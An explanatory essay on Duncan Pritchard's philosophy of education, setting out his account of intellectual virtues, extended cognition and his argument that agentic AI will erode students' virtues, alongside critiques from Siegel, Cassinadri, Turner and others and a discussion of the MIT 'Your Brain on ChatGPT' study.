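# Duncan Pritchard on Generative AI and the Intellectual Virtues of Students

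## What does Pritchard think education is for?

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks education exists to build intellectual character. He argues that students will lose that character if they let generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text on request) do their reading, reasoning and writing. Students who keep it, he says, will make much better use of AI. Pritchard is a distinguished professor at the University of California, Irvine, where he works on epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and directs the Anteater Virtues, a project that teaches intellectual character across the campus.

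Talking to Aaron James, who chairs his department, Pritchard illustrated the worry with a student essay. AI can produce the essay, but the student's mind develops through the thinking, reading and arguing that normally go into writing one. In a podcast from UC Irvine (2025), he said it worries him when students "get the grade but didn't learn anything". How much this matters depends on what education is for, since a student who needed only the grade has lost nothing. His claim about AI therefore relies on a claim about education, which he had been defending since at least 2013, well before chatbots could write a passable essay.

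### Knowing and understanding

In *Cultivating Intellectual Virtues*, Pritchard (2022) accepts that education has social, practical and political purposes, but he takes its basic purpose to be epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge and inquiry. A programme designed to teach only falsehoods would not count as education. Pritchard thinks this purpose requires more than supplying useful facts and cognitive skills, which are abilities such as memory or arithmetic that people judge by how reliable and useful they are. Rote drill could supply both, and he remarks that if drill were enough, a security guard might do the job as well as a teacher.

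Suppose a pupil learns her multiplication tables by chanting them. She can say that 7 × 8 is 56 and that 8 × 7 is 56, and she never gets either wrong. Her teacher also tells her the general principle, that the order of the numbers makes no difference in multiplication, and she believes it. She now knows the principle, because knowing something can take no more than hearing it from a good source. Then one day she lays out seven rows of eight counters on a tray and gives the tray a quarter turn. She has eight rows of seven, and the same counters. Now she sees why the principle has to hold for any two whole numbers, and why two lines of the table were really one fact. She may go on to ask whether order matters in subtraction. (The rote learner of arithmetic is Pritchard's own example; the counters merely spell it out.)

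She has gained understanding. In *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard (2018) describes this as grasping why something is true and how its parts relate, and being able to use that grasp. A teacher can't give a pupil understanding just by stating the reason. If the teacher added "because you can turn the tray", the pupil could memorise that too and repeat it in the exam. A good explanation may prompt understanding, but the pupil still has to grasp it.

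Pritchard connects this with a contrast between passive and active knowing. People know a lot passively, as when they open their eyes in the morning and see what is in the room, or trust an expert. He doesn't object to this, and told James in *Anteater Virtues* that knowledge is "a good thing to have". But he thinks people value active knowing more, where someone seeks an answer because she wants to know, and checks whether what she hears is true. The pupil chanting her tables knows them passively, but when she uses the tray she is inquiring.

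### Virtues and skills

Pritchard uses the term "intellectual virtues" for the traits that make someone an active knower. They are admirable, cultivated character traits, such as curiosity or intellectual humility, that are driven by valuing the truth. Most of his case depends on distinguishing them from cognitive skills. He drew this distinction most fully in the 2018 paper, where he asks what teachers would have left to do if everyone had neuromedia, an imagined technology that would work so closely with the brain that looking up the number of Saturn's moons would feel like remembering it.

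Intellectual virtue depends above all on motive. A person with an intellectual virtue wants the truth for its own sake. Someone who acts humbly in seminars to impress people does not have the virtue of humility, however convincing the act. Skill at arithmetic does not require this motive, since a pupil can multiply perfectly while caring only about getting a gold star.

A virtue also lies between two vices, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. A person can have too little conscientiousness, or so much that they obsess over trivial details. Too much curiosity can lead to pointless inquiries. Pritchard argues that skills have no such upper limit, because more reliable eyesight or arithmetic is always an improvement.

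Skills and virtues also differ in the kind of value they have. People value a skill for its usefulness, so they can let it go without intellectual fault once it stops being useful. A pupil who grows up, buys a calculator and forgets her eight times table is not at fault in this way, but she would be if she let her curiosity go because it was no longer useful. Pritchard thinks the virtues are useful but also worth having for their own sake, because they are part of a flourishing human life.

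People also acquire skills and virtues differently. Some skills are innate and others develop through mere exposure, whereas a virtue takes reflection and practice, ideally in imitation of someone who already has it. By 2022 Pritchard was adding that the practice should make the virtue second nature, so that people need to reflect to acquire it but not every time they use it. A virtue also fades if a person stops exercising it. "Being virtuous is not like riding a bike", he told Babri and Ozaki, who profiled the Irvine project. This last contrast is weaker than the others, because Pritchard says only that skills *often* survive neglect, and languages and mental arithmetic get rusty too.

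Finally, the virtues guide how we use our skills. Pritchard compares Sherlock Holmes with Dr Watson. Both men see the open window and the revolver on the mantelpiece, and Watson's eyesight may be as good as Holmes's. But Holmes has the virtue of being observant. He uses his eyesight and the facts he knows to pursue a question he has chosen, until he understands that someone has faked the murder scene.

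Pritchard's most frequent example is a lawyer. In the 2018 version, a prosecutor privately thinks the defendant is innocent yet builds the strongest possible case for guilt. He weighs evidence superbly, spots the weak points in an argument and knows which inferences a court will accept, but he does not care what happened. Pritchard adds in a note that most real advocates are not like this, since a lawyer can care about the truth and still argue one side for the sake of a fair trial. By stipulation, the prosecutor in the example has no such reason and wants to win.

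By the contrasts above, the lawyer has skills but not intellectual virtues. He would stop taking care over evidence if carelessness won more cases. Pritchard told James that we might admire the lawyer's record in court, but not his intellectual character. He therefore wants universities to teach more than critical thinking, because a course that trained and tested only the skills of argument could give this lawyer top marks. Pritchard holds that anyone with the intellectual virtues will think critically, because caring about the truth means taking care over evidence, but the lawyer shows that someone can think critically without having those virtues.

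The virtues also support intellectual autonomy, the ability to form one's own views and decide which questions matter (the 2018 paper calls it "epistemic autonomy"). The pupil with the counters wonders about subtraction because she is curious, not because someone set her the question, though skills may help her answer it. Autonomy in this sense is compatible with accepting help, since intellectual humility includes a willingness to learn from experts. Pritchard traces the ideal to Wilhelm von Humboldt, John Henry Newman and John Dewey, who, as he reads them, all thought that a university should cultivate freedom of mind. Citing Dewey is awkward because Pritchard argues that education has one overarching epistemic aim, whereas Dewey, as Axtell (2024) points out in *A Deweyan Critique of the Critical Thinking versus Character Education Debate*, was very reluctant to name any single overall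 aim for education.

### If education only supplied facts and skills

Pritchard's main inference about AI from this account is that if education only meant getting students to reproduce facts and perform tasks, and machines did both as well or better, schools could dispense with teachers and upgrade the machines. He had reached this point in 2018 by imagining neuromedia and asking why anyone should be taught a foreign language if the technology lets them speak it at once. He thinks the threat from AI is close. In *Interview Duncan H. Pritchard*, he told Silva (2025) that on a purely instrumental view of education, where it just provides useful knowledge and skills, AI will replace the whole sector "before long". He gave James the example of coding, which he said everyone was learning a few years ago but a student would now be unwise to learn.

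This argument against the instrumental view is weaker than it sounds. AI may make much of education redundant, and perhaps it should. A theory can be true even if it has bad consequences for universities. In the 2022 chapter, Pritchard argues more carefully that if we believe no amount of technology would remove the need for education, then we already believe that education does more than supply facts and skills. But someone who doubts the first claim need not accept the second. The example of the rote learner supports his view better, because that student's schooling looks poor whether or not a machine could replace it.

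A defender of useful skills could also count the virtues among them. Employers presumably like curious people who understand what they are doing, and skills that outlast a change of software are worth more than skills that don't. According to LearningWell's *Knowledge and Virtue at the University of California, Irvine*, Pritchard himself wins over sceptics by presenting the virtues as durable skills that will stay with students for life. This is consistent with his view that the virtues are useful as well as good in themselves. But by his definition, a student who practises curiosity purely for her career has not acquired the virtue. The pitch might get her into the classroom, but she would still have to come to value curiosity for its own sake.

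### Why not critical thinking?

The more serious rivals are philosophers who agree with Pritchard that education should form the mind, but think "critical thinking" describes that aim better. Their leading figure is Harvey Siegel of the University of Miami. In *Rational Thinking and Intellectually Virtuous Thinking*, Siegel (2023) describes a critical thinker as someone "appropriately moved by reasons". This requires both skill in assessing reasons and what he calls the critical spirit, a set of dispositions to look for reasons, weigh them fairly, and believe and act on the result. He includes open-mindedness and intellectual humility among these dispositions.

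This blunts the lawyer example. The prosecutor has the skill, but it is doubtful that he has the critical spirit, so he tells against teaching argument as a bare technique and hardly touches Siegel. (Siegel complains that another defender of the virtues, Jason Baehr, wrote as if the critical spirit were not part of his view at all.)

Siegel's test case is harder for Pritchard. Jack, Jill and Josh all read the scientific literature on cattle and methane. Jack, who reasons from a love of truth and understanding, concludes that he should stop eating meat. Jill reaches the same conclusion because her parents and teachers raised her to think she has a duty to match her beliefs and actions to the evidence. Josh accepts the evidence but keeps eating meat. Jack's thinking is critical and virtuous, and Josh's is neither. Siegel says Jill's is critical but not virtuous, because she lacks the love of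 truth. Pritchard needs to explain what education would gain by insisting that she have it.

The closest Pritchard comes to an answer is that people whose critical skills rest on valuing the truth will end up displaying the virtues anyway. That does not cover Jill, who by stipulation has some other motive. But in *Educating for Virtuous Intellectual Character and Valuing Truth*, Pritchard (2023) explains valuing the truth broadly, to include respect for accuracy, reasons and evidence. On that reading, Jill arguably has the motive already, and Pritchard and Siegel have little left to disagree about. Siegel himself calls the two positions "very close" and takes part of the blame for how heated the dispute became.

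Another objection is that teaching for virtue settles in advance which values students should hold, when a teacher who respects them would let them decide for themselves. Pritchard replies that the only value he builds in is truth, and that it is hard to see what education would be without it. Putting students' autonomy first is also a value commitment. And students cannot make up their own minds competently unless they care about getting the relevant facts right, so autonomy depends on a concern for truth.

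That much seems right, but Pritchard's next step is less convincing. He argues that students taught that truth matters only when it is useful would have no reason not to parrot answers they don't understand, as long as they passed. This describes the pupil chanting her tables and a student handing in a chatbot's essay well, but Siegel doesn't propose teaching students that. He says he would be happy if education gave students a love of truth, and denies only that they need it to think critically. A teacher can show the pupil why the tray of counters works without telling her what ultimately makes knowing it worthwhile.

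Axtell adds to the worry about values by pointing out that people can apply a word like "humility" to different things while it keeps its favourable connotation. His example is the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who counts deference to the religious authority of one's own tradition as an expression of intellectual humility. Many others would use the word for the habit of admitting one's limitations, and a student might not notice the difference. So a curriculum in the virtues can promote values besides truth, depending on who picks the examples. Pritchard's defence is that students with the virtues will be well placed to spot such shifts in meaning, which is plausible for students who already have them.

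Kotzee, Carter and Siegel also argue that the virtues give too little guidance about how to think. Telling a pupil who is stuck on fractions to be tenacious does not give her a next step, such as drawing a diagram. McKeon and Ferkany defend the virtues approach in their reply, *Action Guidance and Educating for Intellectual Virtue* (2023), and Siegel accepts that they may be right that what he calls the critical spirit is just as hard to teach.

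The argument about AI doesn't depend much on who is right in this dispute. Siegel's critical thinker has to weigh reasons and be moved by them. A student who accepts a chatbot's verdict on the methane evidence without looking at the evidence has done neither, whatever her motives.

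## When does technology improve a student's thinking?

Pritchard thinks that relying on technology is not in itself bad for the mind. Years before ChatGPT appeared, he defended calculators in schools against people who thought they made education less demanding. He starts his 2014 paper, *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, with a complaint common among older people in Britain that they had to do hard sums in their heads at school, while today's children use a device.

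Pritchard points out that the grandparents had a practical reason to learn. Before Britain decimalised its currency in 1971, a shilling was 12 pennies and a pound was 20 shillings. There were no mass-produced pocket calculators yet, so a shopper who couldn't add in her head would struggle to keep to a budget. Simpler money and cheap computing have since made the skill much less important. This explains why schools might teach less mental arithmetic, but the grandparents could accept it and still say that the children's minds are weaker. To answer them, Pritchard relies on the theory of extended cognition, according to which a tool can become a proper part of a person's thinking.

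### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) introduce the theory with the video game Tetris, where players turn falling shapes to fit them into slots. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about a second. Choosing and pressing the rotate button takes about a third of that, and players often press it to find out whether the shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that turned the shape as fast as the button does, Clark and Chalmers think the implant would clearly be part of her thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside her skull. Under this parity test, we should call a process outside the head cognitive if we would call it cognitive inside the head.

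Clark and Chalmers's most famous example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, finds that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is fine, remembers the address and walks there too. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They even hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook. Pritchard's argument doesn't depend on this further claim.

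Clark later proposed three conditions that a resource such as a notebook must meet to count, which Pritchard, English and Ravenscroft (2021) set out in *Extended cognition, assistive technology and education*. The person must have the resource reliably to hand and normally use it, must be able to get at the information easily, and must trust that information more or less automatically, as he would a clear memory.

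Pritchard still doubts that Otto passes the parity test. Otto experiences the notebook as an instrument he consults, whereas nobody experiences their own memory that way. The notebook also has only limited interaction with the rest of his thinking. Defenders of Otto can reply that the test is about what a process does, not how it feels, and Pritchard acknowledges this in a note. Pritchard's other reason is that he and his co-authors are inclined to credit the notebook, rather than Otto's own abilities, when Otto gets to the museum. But that intuition is open to dispute, since Otto wrote the address down and thought to look for it.

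### Neuromedia and extended knowledge

Pritchard's stronger case is neuromedia, the imagined technology whose answers arrive as if remembered. Its users would often be unable to tell whether an answer came from the device or from their own memory. Engineers might achieve this with implants, or by surrounding people with devices that respond to each of them individually. Pritchard places a smartwatch somewhere between neuromedia and the notebook. Its wearer may eventually stop noticing that she is using it. A glance at it may prompt a memory that affects what she does next, and what she does may then bring up new information.

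This seamlessness makes neuromedia a good example of extended cognition, but it also makes errors harder to trace. Pritchard asks whether a witness would mislead a court if part of her testimony came from the technology without her realising it. He also notes that companies could use neuromedia to deceive people. He sets these problems aside and assumes that the device enhances its user's mind, so his optimism depends on this assumption.

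Pritchard thinks that when neuromedia supplies the right number of moons for Saturn, the user can know it, rather than just have a correct number in her head. He calls this extended knowledge. He works within virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the knower. On his version, a person knows something only if her getting it right is significantly due to her own cognitive agency, meaning the exercise of her own abilities. This rules out someone who relies on hunches, even if the hunches happen to be reliable. But she can still depend on things outside herself, just as people see through their own abilities even though they need good light.

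For the credit to go to the user, the tool must be integrated into her cognitive character, the connected set of abilities and traits with which she thinks. Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, explains integration by comparing it with how the senses work. What a person sees brings back memories, which affect where she looks next. If she remembers parking in the garage but seems to see her car in the street, she will stop to work out what has gone wrong. Similarly, a device is integrated when its output affects her other thinking and her other thinking affects how she uses it.

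To have extended knowledge, a student does not need independent evidence that the device is reliable. People trust their eyes without first checking that they are reliable, and Pritchard thinks that requiring such a check would turn the device back into an instrument she has decided to use. Extended knowledge is therefore easy to acquire, and a student could have a great deal of it without being at all reflective.

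### The whiteboard and the calculator

Pritchard applied these ideas to schools by comparing two children. A teacher shows the first child how to do sums on a whiteboard. She practises on the board and on paper until she can do fairly complex sums in her head without them. The second child starts in the same way and learns what adding and multiplying are. But when the calculations become complex, her teacher encourages her to use a calculator, and she keeps using one permanently. The teacher intends this, because the child can expect to have one with her in normal life.

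Educationalists call the temporary support that a teacher gives a learner "scaffolding". The first child gets what Pritchard calls non-extended scaffolding, which builds an ability that she can use without the technology. The second gets extended scaffolding, which builds a lasting ability that includes the technology. Pritchard compares extended scaffolding to building a bridge over a gorge. The workers take down the scaffolding but leave a permanent connection between the two sides. The calculator is part of the bridge, and the scaffolding is how the teacher introduces it.

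Pritchard denies that the second child's education is dumbed down. That criticism depends on counting only what a child can do unaided, and by that measure the second child may well have fewer cognitive powers. But if the calculator is part of her cognitive process, her powers have grown. Her correct answers are also still significantly due to her, since she has learned arithmetic and mastered the calculator. Pritchard adds that if a school aims to build this kind of ability, the best exam might be one where she has the calculator.

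A sceptic could say that the child has only acquired an ordinary skill of using calculators, located in her head. Pritchard replies that this view conflicts with a thriving research programme in cognitive science, and that nothing in virtue epistemology requires thinking to happen only inside the body. These points entitle him to describe the child as he does, but they don't force the sceptic to agree.

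His later work makes the example harder to defend. In 2014 he set aside the question of what makes an instrument part of a cognitive process. In 2018 he doubted that Otto's notebook qualified, because Otto experiences it as an instrument, and a child who types 347 × 28 into a calculator surely experiences the calculator in the same way. Clark and Chalmers, by contrast, would count a calculator that was always there when its owner needed it.

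The verdict on the child's education may still hold, whether or not the technology counts as part of her mind. She understands multiplication and can solve harder problems than she could alone. She owes much of this to her early lessons. Without them, she would get right answers that she doesn't understand, like the pupil who chants her tables. Pritchard limits the 2014 argument to the education of children, so it does not apply directly to what university students may hand over to a machine.

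### Max and the braille devices

Pritchard found a more convincing real case in special needs education. He worked with Andrea English and John Ravenscroft of the University of Edinburgh on assistive technology, meaning devices designed to help people with disabilities. Their pilot study was a group interview in May 2018 with five teachers at a British school for children with impaired vision. The researchers wanted to know how a device stops being a mere instrument and becomes part of a learner's thinking.

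They focus on a boy they call Max, who is blind and has some hearing loss. Max had used an old braille device for email, Facebook, stories and all his schoolwork, but its maker was about to stop supporting it. The school moved him to a new one, the BrailleNote Touch. He lost work on it, ran into other faults and stopped trusting it. The teachers had not had full training on it. They brought in a specialist, who dealt with nearly all the concerns Max had listed, but Max still wasn't won over.

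Max then tried another device, the Brailliant, and took to it so well that his family bought him one. Many of its commands were similar to ones he already knew. When his teacher typed on a keyboard, the words came up in braille, and reading them was much faster for Max than listening. They started teasing each other about chess. Soon Max was doing things on the Brailliant that his teacher didn't know how to do.

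Pritchard and colleagues conclude that the first replacement, the BrailleNote Touch, remained an instrument for Max, while the Brailliant began to become an extension of himself, even though he struggled with both. They describe his struggle with the Brailliant as productive, because it got him reflecting and solving problems, and his struggle with the BrailleNote Touch as destructive, because it put him off. So seamless use in their sense can include getting stuck, provided the learner responds by working out what to do.

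This is thin evidence for extended cognition. The researchers heard about Max only from his teachers, and chose his case because it illustrated the kinds of struggle that interested them. Everything the teachers described also fits a simpler explanation, that the Brailliant was a better tool for Max and more like the one he had lost. The researchers themselves call for further study.

Their practical advice is more persuasive. If a device is part of a pupil's cognitive character, taking it away during the school holidays harms him, and there is little reason to test him without it. They doubt that pupils in ordinary schools have such a close relationship with their technology.

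### Can extended cognition settle the matter?

Cassinadri (2024) challenges this optimism most directly, in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*. He agrees with Pritchard that education should develop students' cognitive character, but he thinks this creates a tension. Students need practice with the tools they will use in real life, but relying on those tools may weaken their abilities or stop those abilities from developing. He reads Pritchard as resolving the tension with extended cognition. If the tool becomes part of the student's cognitive character, the student gives up no abilities by relying on it.

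The first of Cassinadri's four objections is that philosophers disagree about the conditions for extended cognition. On a rival theory, embedded cognition, tools affect thinking but are never part of it. He argues that the two theories make the same predictions, so evidence can't show which is right. Second, even if philosophers agreed on the conditions, teachers might not be able to recognise them in a classroom. Third, many uses of technology would not meet the conditions. Pritchard had conceded in a 2016 chapter that cognitive extension may be rare, in which case his theory "would not gain us much purchase on the problem in hand".

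The fourth objection is that a tool might extend one ability while damaging another ability or an intellectual virtue, which Cassinadri calls a cognitive trade-off. For instance, Turner (2022) argues in *Neuromedia, Cognitive Offloading, and Intellectual Perseverance* that neuromedia, Pritchard's own favourite example, could harm people's disposition to persist with intellectual goals when they meet difficulties.

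Cassinadri therefore proposes looking at what a tool does in each task, whether or not it extends the mind. He treats ChatGPT as a cognitive artifact, an object people use to help with a cognitive task, and borrows a classification from the philosopher Marco Fasoli. A satnav is substitutive when a driver who could find the way on her own just follows its instructions. It is complementary when she combines its information with her own memory of the route and does most of the navigating herself. It is constitutive when her sense of direction is so poor that she couldn't get there without it.

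ChatGPT can play more than one of these roles at once. If a student asks it for several examples of a concept and then works out whether each one fits, it substitutes for her in inventing the examples and complements her effort to understand the concept. Cassinadri was writing about a version that ran on GPT-3.5, an early model, but the classification works just as well for a chatbot that can do more of the task.

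Teachers then have to ask which ability the tool might replace, whether losing it matters in that context, and whether the student gains enough elsewhere to make up for it. A teacher might ban calculators while young children are learning arithmetic but welcome them in a physics exam. Sometimes an ability is worth keeping even though a machine normally does the job. Cassinadri cites two studies in which some pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated planes flew poorly by hand.

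Pritchard's integration condition partly answers the first two objections. It gives a teacher something to look for, such as whether a student notices when the tool's answer conflicts with something she already knows. But it doesn't specify how much integration is enough, and a believer in embedded cognition could accept all the same observations. It does deal with the worry that extended cognition might excuse a student who pastes in a chatbot's essay, because her success isn't significantly due to her own agency, as Pritchard requires. Cassinadri himself accepts that, for Pritchard, merely substitutive use would probably not count as extended cognition.

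The condition makes the third objection more serious, because it reduces the number of tools that qualify. It also can't resolve the fourth, because integration makes the knowledge the student's own without making her any more curious. Pritchard imagines a child who has immediate access to a wealth of facts through an integrated device, and who knows them, but never questions them or uses them in an inquiry of her own. He thinks a school system that produced such a child would be seriously deficient.

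Weighing gains against losses case by case requires some view of which parts of a student's mind matter most. Pritchard and Cassinadri therefore both need Pritchard's account of the virtues to decide which trade-offs are acceptable. Cassinadri says he can't offer a complete view of his own, and for now he adopts Pritchard's, which puts the intellectual virtues first.

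## Why does he think AI will weaken students' minds?

Pritchard approves of technology when its users stay in charge of the thinking. His 2026 paper, "Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will", explains why he expects agentic AI, which plans and carries out whole tasks with little direction from the user, to be different. He summarised the argument for James and in the abstract of an April 2026 talk to education researchers, *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*. In these summaries he claims that people can't offload their intellectual virtues to AI, and that their virtues will decay if AI does the work that exercises them. Offloading means letting a tool do cognitive work that one would otherwise do oneself. He treats the two claims as one, but they need separate support, because the first could be true even if nobody's virtues ever decayed.

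### Why can't AI take over a virtue?

The no-offloading argument goes roughly like this:

1. People make themselves smarter with technology by handing lower-level work to it, while their own high-level "executive" abilities direct that work.
2. The intellectual virtues are among these executive abilities.
3. Whatever directs the offloading can't itself be offloaded.

So AI can't substitute for intellectual virtue. The philosopher J. Adam Carter, whom Turner quotes, supports the last premise by saying that offloading can't go "all the way down", because somebody has to manage the tools.

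Suppose a student has to write an essay on whether voting should be compulsory. She might ask AI for Australian turnout figures to help her pursue a question that interests her. Or she might have AI write the whole essay, including deciding what to argue. Even if the AI does this well, she will be no more curious or careful than before, just as she wouldn't be if a clever roommate had written it.

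The argument therefore applies even if AI weighs evidence better than any professor, because a student who leaves that work to AI hasn't weighed the evidence herself. In the interview, Pritchard says that executive abilities can't be offloaded, then agrees with James that getting AI to do "the high-level stuff" would undermine our powers. These claims are consistent because a student can hand the task of directing to AI, but not the trait itself.

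It doesn't follow that she will lose the trait. A car can't be fit on its driver's behalf, but plenty of drivers are fit.

Pritchard's earlier work also casts doubt on the premise that people's virtues direct their offloading. In 2018, he allowed that a device could become part of someone's thinking without any reflection on her part. His example of the child who knows many facts through a device and never questions them depends on this. In an earlier chapter that Turner quotes, he had said that a student makes a device part of her thinking only if she uses it with virtues such as conscientiousness, and the new argument sounds closer to that view. He can avoid the inconsistency by restricting the premise to people who use technology well, but then it doesn't cover the careless student he worries about.

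### Could a device be part of a virtue?

Pritchard considered this possibility in 2018. He imagined a portable device that questions its user whenever she jumps to a conclusion. Over time she uses it so smoothly that it works like a mental habit of her own. He accepts that she then has an extended skill, but says it isn't yet a virtue, because she may not care about the truth. If she does come to care, and relies on the device because it helps her find the truth, he thinks the device goes back to being an instrument and the virtue belongs to her alone.

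I don't find the last step convincing.

People can think about their eyesight, decide that it is good enough to drive with, and go on seeing as effortlessly as before. Similarly, someone could think about the device, endorse it, and then stop noticing it. Pritchard's later view that a virtue should become second nature makes this easier to imagine.

Turner calls the idea of extended virtue highly controversial, but lists several philosophers who promote it, including Heather Battaly in her 2018 chapter "Extending epistemic virtue". He reports that Battaly thinks a virtue must be a character trait, but that people need not be responsible for having it. If that is right, Pritchard needs a further reason to insist that a person must reflectively endorse a trait before it counts as a virtue.

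Even so, Turner says that most writers on extended virtue require the person to engage actively with the device and manage it responsibly. A student who pastes an essay title into a chatbot does neither, so Pritchard could still be right about her even if he is wrong about extended virtue.

Pritchard accepts that technology can help people develop virtues. In 2018, he described a project in two Scottish prisons that combined an offline version of an online philosophy course with group discussion. After a couple of months, he reports, the prisoners reasoned more clearly and stuck with hard problems for longer. He claims only that this brought them closer to intellectual virtue.

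### What does the student lose?

The decay argument is about practice:

1. Intellectual virtues need practice, and fade without it.
2. Students get much of this practice from the reading, thinking, reasoning and arguing that go into work such as essays.
3. AI can produce the work without the student doing these things, and students will often let it.
4. They won't get enough practice elsewhere.

So their virtues will degrade over time. Pritchard leaves the fourth premise unstated, but he needs it, because a student who skips her essays might still argue about politics with her friends every night. He does tell James that AI will make us all stupider "unless" we keep doing the things that cultivate our virtues, a condition the paper's title leaves out.

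If the student had written the voting essay herself, she might have found that a statistic she liked didn't support her view, or had to start again after reading a good objection. That would have given her practice in humility and tenacity. Missing this practice once does her virtues little harm, but missing it regularly over a whole degree would harm them.

Her understanding suffers immediately, but only on this topic. She can tell her tutor that compulsory voting raises turnout, but if he asks why higher turnout would make a government more legitimate, she can't answer. She could still fix this by working through the essay and questioning each step.

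She also gives up some intellectual autonomy, because she hasn't formed the essay's view or decided which considerations matter. People can accept help and remain autonomous, but help can steer them more than they intend. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's own use of AI, describes a study of novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney. Their designs were less varied than those of designers who used image search or no aid, and they often copied elements from the AI's pictures.

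### Could AI teach her instead?

The effect on understanding depends heavily on what the student asks AI to do. In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) asks whether ChatGPT could be a good teacher. She thinks a teacher who wants pupils to understand should follow the best evidence, see the subject from the pupil's position and care about the pupil's intellectual well-being. In her example, a pupil sees flamingos at Lake Constance in mid-November and assumes they escaped from a zoo. The teacher realises he thinks the lake is too cold for wild flamingos. She points out that she and the pupil are both wearing shirts, and suggests that the climate is changing.

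Malfatti told ChatGPT that she had seen flamingos there, adding only "Weird, right?" It suggested that the birds might have migrated unusually, escaped or been deliberately released. When she asked for help convincing her friends that the Earth is flat, it gave her some arguments but warned her that the evidence was against those arguments. She concludes that ChatGPT can behave much like a good teacher but can't care about a learner, because caring requires the right motive.

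In this small test, Malfatti tried a handful of prompts and judged the answers herself. She did not measure whether anyone learned from them. But the student could plausibly improve her understanding by writing a draft and asking ChatGPT to attack it. ChatGPT's lack of care matters more when the student asks for the wrong thing. Malfatti compares a caring teacher to a grandmother who refuses a child more sweets, and a teacher who cared about the student would refuse to write her essay.

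### Why essays but not long division?

Pritchard is happy for children to do complex sums on a calculator. Since long division also takes patience and care, he needs to explain why having AI write an essay is worse.

His account of the virtues suggests that essays differ from long division in the decisions they require. In long division, the pupil follows a fixed procedure. She doesn't choose the question or decide which sources to trust, and she has little to be open-minded about. A good essay requires her to make these decisions, which are the kind the virtues govern. This is a reason to value open-ended work, whether or not it is an essay. Filling in a five-paragraph template is more like long division, while looking for a mathematical proof may be more like writing the voting essay.

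Turner adds that AI and calculators differ in scale. He argues that virtues require sustained active thinking, which offloading reduces, so excessive offloading can stop virtues from developing. Whether offloading is excessive depends on how often people use a tool and how many kinds of task they give it. People use a calculator occasionally and for one kind of task, whereas a student can use AI all day for nearly everything she studies.

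He then asks which mental actions a particular virtue requires, and whether the tool takes them over. Perseverance, for example, requires overcoming obstacles. Turner imagines John, who has a paper to write but whose mind wanders whenever the work gets hard. A brain implant finds his sources, condenses them and drafts an outline. Turner argues that the implant makes John more efficient but not more persevering, because it removes the obstacles. Students can now have a chatbot do all three jobs without an implant.

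Turner doesn't think the damage is inevitable. John could offload only the dull parts and persevere with the rest. People who drive to work still run on treadmills, and people with powerful AI could set aside time for mental exercise. But a student essay is already mental exercise. A tutor who sets an essay on compulsory voting doesn't need the essay itself, and sets it so that the student will do the work. This makes Pritchard's argument stronger for students than for people whose employers need the finished document.

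However, students' motives pose a problem for this argument. By Pritchard's definition, a student who writes essays only for the grade isn't exercising intellectual virtue, however hard she works. AI may deprive her of a chance to acquire that virtue, but it can't weaken what she doesn't yet have. A student who already loves the truth has the least reason to let AI write her essay, and in 2018 Pritchard said that an intellectually virtuous person would make sure she could manage without her technology. So the argument applies best to students whose virtues are still forming. There are presumably many of them, but they risk never developing these virtues rather than losing them.

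### Does it have to be an agent?

Pritchard probably singles out agentic AI in his title because agents take over more of directing the work. An ordinary chatbot can also write the voting essay, but the student usually has to word her request, judge the answer and ask again. Given the assignment sheet, an agent can find the reading, choose a thesis and revise its own draft.

Turner anticipated this when he answered the objection that managing our tools is itself demanding mental work. He said that people would increasingly offload the managing too, as tools became more autonomous. The decay argument therefore applies to chatbots whenever students use them to replace their own reading and reasoning, and agents make it easier to replace all of it. But the argument doesn't apply to every use of agents. A student who had several agents defend rival views on compulsory voting, and then judged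 between them, might think harder than one who summarised a textbook by herself.

In the talk abstract, Pritchard adds that AI will become a seamless part of students' thinking, and using it will feel as natural as using their own memory or reasoning. When he wrote about neuromedia, this seamlessness helped to explain how the answers could count as the user's own knowledge, but now it worries him. If asking AI feels like remembering, a student may never stop to decide whether to think for herself. And because the AI will often produce better results, she will be less inclined to develop her own abilities.

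This is a prediction, and the essay example doesn't fit it very well. A student who pastes a title into a chatbot knows that she is using a tool, and Pritchard took that kind of awareness as a reason to doubt that Otto's notebook was part of Otto's mind. Suggestions that appear while she types fit the prediction better.

Pritchard expects AI to degrade abilities such as memory and reasoning. But these are skills, and by his own account people may let skills go once they stop being useful. He needs to show that the intellectual virtues would degrade too. That seems likely if students lose the ability to reason, since it is hard to take proper care over evidence without being able to assess it, but it is less clear for memory.

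### The brain study he cites

Pritchard's evidence that AI will weaken students' minds is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG). As *PAUSE* summarises it, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and executive control. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects lingered when they later wrote without help. The researchers called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

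In a final session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, memory-related brain activity seemed weaker in people who went from ChatGPT to writing unaided than in those who started unaided and used ChatGPT later. This fits Pritchard's view that people who have developed their own minds will use AI better, but 18 people are too few to confirm it.

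In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) recommend interpreting some of the results more conservatively. They raise concerns about the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting, and whether other researchers could reproduce the analyses. Kosmyna has said the study did not find that AI made participants "stupid".

Even if the results hold up, they give Pritchard only indirect support. Weaker connectivity may just mean that the task was easier. The poor recall is stronger evidence, because people who can't remember their own essay probably haven't understood much of it. But nobody tested whether the participants had become less curious or less humble.

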